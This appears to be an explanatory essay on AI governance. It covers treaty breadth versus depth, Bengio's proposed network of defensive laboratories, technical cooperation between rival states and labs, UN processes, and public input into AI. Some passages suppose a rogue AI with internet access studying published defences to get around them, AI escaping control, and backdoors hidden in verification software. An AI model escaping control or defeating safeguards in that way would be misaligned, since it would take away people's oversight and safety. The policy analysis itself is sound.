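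Downs and colleagues suspected that treaties with many members tend to be shallow, but wrote that they did not know whether states had to choose between broad membership and depth. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that they do only if every member must adopt the same policy. If eleven countries vote on a single pollution limit, the majority settles on the limit that the sixth-strictest country prefers. If only the five strictest join, they settle on the third-strictest country's preference, which is a stricter limit. But if the treaty can set a separate limit for each country, admitting a lax country need not loosen anyone else's limit, and excluding it only loses its contribution.

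The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked this way. Gilligan notes that it took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together used 82% of the main group of these chemicals, and that permitted levels differed among members.

The economist Scott Barrett is less optimistic because countries can also enjoy a treaty's benefits without joining. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that a treaty has to make both joining and complying worthwhile for each country, which often forces a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" agreements. He attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's wide membership to its restrictions on trade with non-members. Downs and colleagues quote his 1994 judgement that the protocol may not have achieved much more than countries would have done separately, but later amendments made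 it much stricter.

Other models give more favorable results for large groups. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) found that an efficient agreement among all countries can hold if they care enough about the future. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements left countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the conflict between having many members and having a deep agreement affects a group's initial trade agreement but not the follow-up ones.

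In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined 211 global environmental treaties and estimated how each kind of provision affected the number of countries that ratified.

| Provision in the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific obligations | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant change |
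| Enforcement | No significant change |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

Precise obligations therefore discourage countries from joining, while aid encourages them. The last figure means that a treaty otherwise likely to attract 20 countries would attract about 150. The aid probably doesn't account for all of this increase, since negotiators who want every country to join are also more likely to offer it. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many enforcement provisions may exist only on paper, which would explain why they don't deter countries from joining, and that the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty. They counted ratifications and did not measure whether pollution fell.

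These results support an AI treaty that gives members different duties. The few countries with leading developers could accept inspections and strict rules on release, while the others report incidents and receive help with testing and defence. Countries could receive vetted access to defensive models as a reward for joining.

Pollution is an imperfect guide, however, because each country's cuts help a little even if others do nothing. A treaty that covered 82% of ozone-destroying chemicals therefore dealt with most of the problem. Covering the same share of developers able to build a dangerous open-weight model might achieve much less, since one release by any of the others would reach everybody. For this danger, it matters more that a treaty should include every country with a capable developer than that it should include many countries, and a lax rule for any country with such a developer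 would weaken everyone's protection.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed a much narrower kind of cooperation. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) calls for a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would build safe AI systems to defend people against rogue ones. Bengio expects regulation to be imperfect, so he wants this network as a "Plan B" in case a rogue AI appears anyway.

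Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories. Bengio thinks private investors would push for market share and governments for military or economic advantage. The rules would forbid the laboratories to pursue market, military or economic dominance. An organisation set up by the member countries would coordinate the laboratories and set safety standards.

He wants several countries involved because one could fail. If a single democracy controlled the best AI and then became a dictatorship, nobody could resist it. If one of several laboratories accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have systems at least as capable to fight it with, provided they had shared their progress. Separate teams would also try different ideas. Computer viruses cross borders, so defending against them requires help from several governments.

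But he would not let the laboratories publish many of their defensive methods. A criminal, or a rogue AI with internet access, could study a published defence and design an attack to get around it. He would also keep secret any discovery that made AI more capable, so that the defenders' systems stayed ahead of any that others could build from published research. He would share some safety methods with all countries, including non-democratic ones, and safe by-products, such as medical applications, with universities and companies. He suggests a link with the United Nations so that a few rich countries don't hold all the power.

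The plan's two parts, using several laboratories and having them share their progress, conflict. If each laboratory independently has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, ten laboratories have about an 18% chance of at least one. Because they share their progress, a leak from any of them could expose the work of all. Sharing may also give their systems the same blind spots. The plan would work better if the laboratories shared warnings and test results freely but trained their systems separately.

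The network would also exclude China, which has some of the strongest developers, so it would protect better against a coup in one democracy than against a race between rival powers. It remains a proposal, and nobody has tested whether defensive AI could contain a more capable rogue system.

### What rivals can share

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accident on either side could have endangered both, and the designs revealed little about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for similar opportunities in AI.

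Researchers asked whether working with a rival would make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They compared four areas of research and found two easier to share than the others.

Verification, which means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, is one area where rival countries might cooperate. A country might prove how much computing power a training run used without revealing how to train the model. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras whose resolution was limited by agreement. Visits to a data centre could still expose its security arrangements, and a rival that helped to write the checking software could hide a backdoor in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying people to find its flaws.

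The other is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or procedures for when a model exceeds a danger threshold. These mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. The main danger is capture, since states and companies often use standards bodies to promote rules that favour them.

Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder. Software for safety research may also speed up ordinary AI development, and tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons can reveal sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out either form of cooperation. They based their ranking on argument and past cases and did not assess how much each area would reduce the risk, so the areas that are easiest to share may not be the most useful.

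Competing AI companies also face legal risks if they cooperate on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways they could do so, including testing each other's models, reporting near misses and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried testing each other's models. But an agreement to pause could look like competitors conspiring to restrict supply, and Felstead argues that fear of American antitrust law may deter even lawful cooperation. He recommends clear guidance and legal protection for safety work. This protection would have to be narrow, because companies could also use a "safety" agreement to keep out smaller rivals.

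The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an information-sharing scheme for its members. In 2025 these were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with no Chinese developers. Few details of the scheme are public.

### Who takes part now

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, looked at participation in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of the initiatives, and only seven countries had joined them all.

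In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. All 118 countries therefore now have a place in at least one process. But the panel's reports aren't allowed to prescribe policy, and the dialogue can't bind anyone. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. Barrett's argument would predict roughly this kind of agreement, which includes nearly every country, requires little of them, and still lacks one of the countries that matter most.

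The network of national AI institutes is smaller and more practical. It began in November 2024 with nine countries, including Kenya, Singapore, Britain and the United States, plus the European Union. China is not a member. Bucknall and colleagues report that the institutes used British and Singaporean software in a first joint test, and later exercises covered AI agents and several languages. The British and American institutes also jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability. Governments now have test scores and methods they previously lacked, but nobody has measured whether these led to safer models or fewer attacks.

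Rivals outside the network sometimes reach narrow agreements. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers one clear danger and exposes no secrets, but neither side can easily check that the other keeps it.

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a promising forum because its members include the United States, China, the European Union and the African Union, which represents 55 states. But its decisions usually need consensus, so any large member could weaken the text. The duty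 to disclose incidents may be the most useful part to save, since governments could define it precisely and it would require very little of countries without leading developers.

### What the public wants

Many Americans would like AI to advance more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

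A public with more influence might therefore make American policy more cautious. Elsewhere the effect could be the opposite. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Such polls also don't show which policies people want. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a pause, stricter tests or protection for jobs, and these would affect catastrophic risk very differently.

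Citizens' assemblies try to get more considered answers by giving a random selection of people time, evidence and experts to question. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 residents for three weekends to write recommendations on AI for the European Union. Such a group can weigh a tradeoff that a poll reduces to one question, but governments are free to ignore its recommendations.

Companies have also used public input to train models. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained one model on the resulting principles and compared it with a model trained on principles the company had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in nine social categories and did equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers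 did not test whether it was harder to misuse for weapons or less likely to escape control.

People consulted about AI don't always agree. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) describes how 30 community organisations in Montreal helped to adapt an image generator to local views of good public spaces. In 2,100 later judgements, residents preferred the adapted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and had no preference 1,100 times. In a separate exercise, discussion brought people closer to agreement on some questions about streets but did not remove their disagreements. Developers can thus move a model towards what participants want, but they still have to decide what to do when people disagree or have no preference.

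No known study links polls, assemblies or public training principles to a lower risk of catastrophe. Existing studies measure opinions, bias and satisfaction, and most of their questions to the public are about everyday behaviour. Ordinary people also have no special advantage in judging whether a model could help make a pathogen.

Randomly chosen panels may help more with the danger of concentrated power. Someone plotting to seize power would find it harder to fill such a panel with loyal supporters than a committee of officials, and its members have no shares in the company they are judging. But a panel protects the public only if it can block decisions, and neither the Belgian residents nor Anthropic's participants had the power to stop a release.
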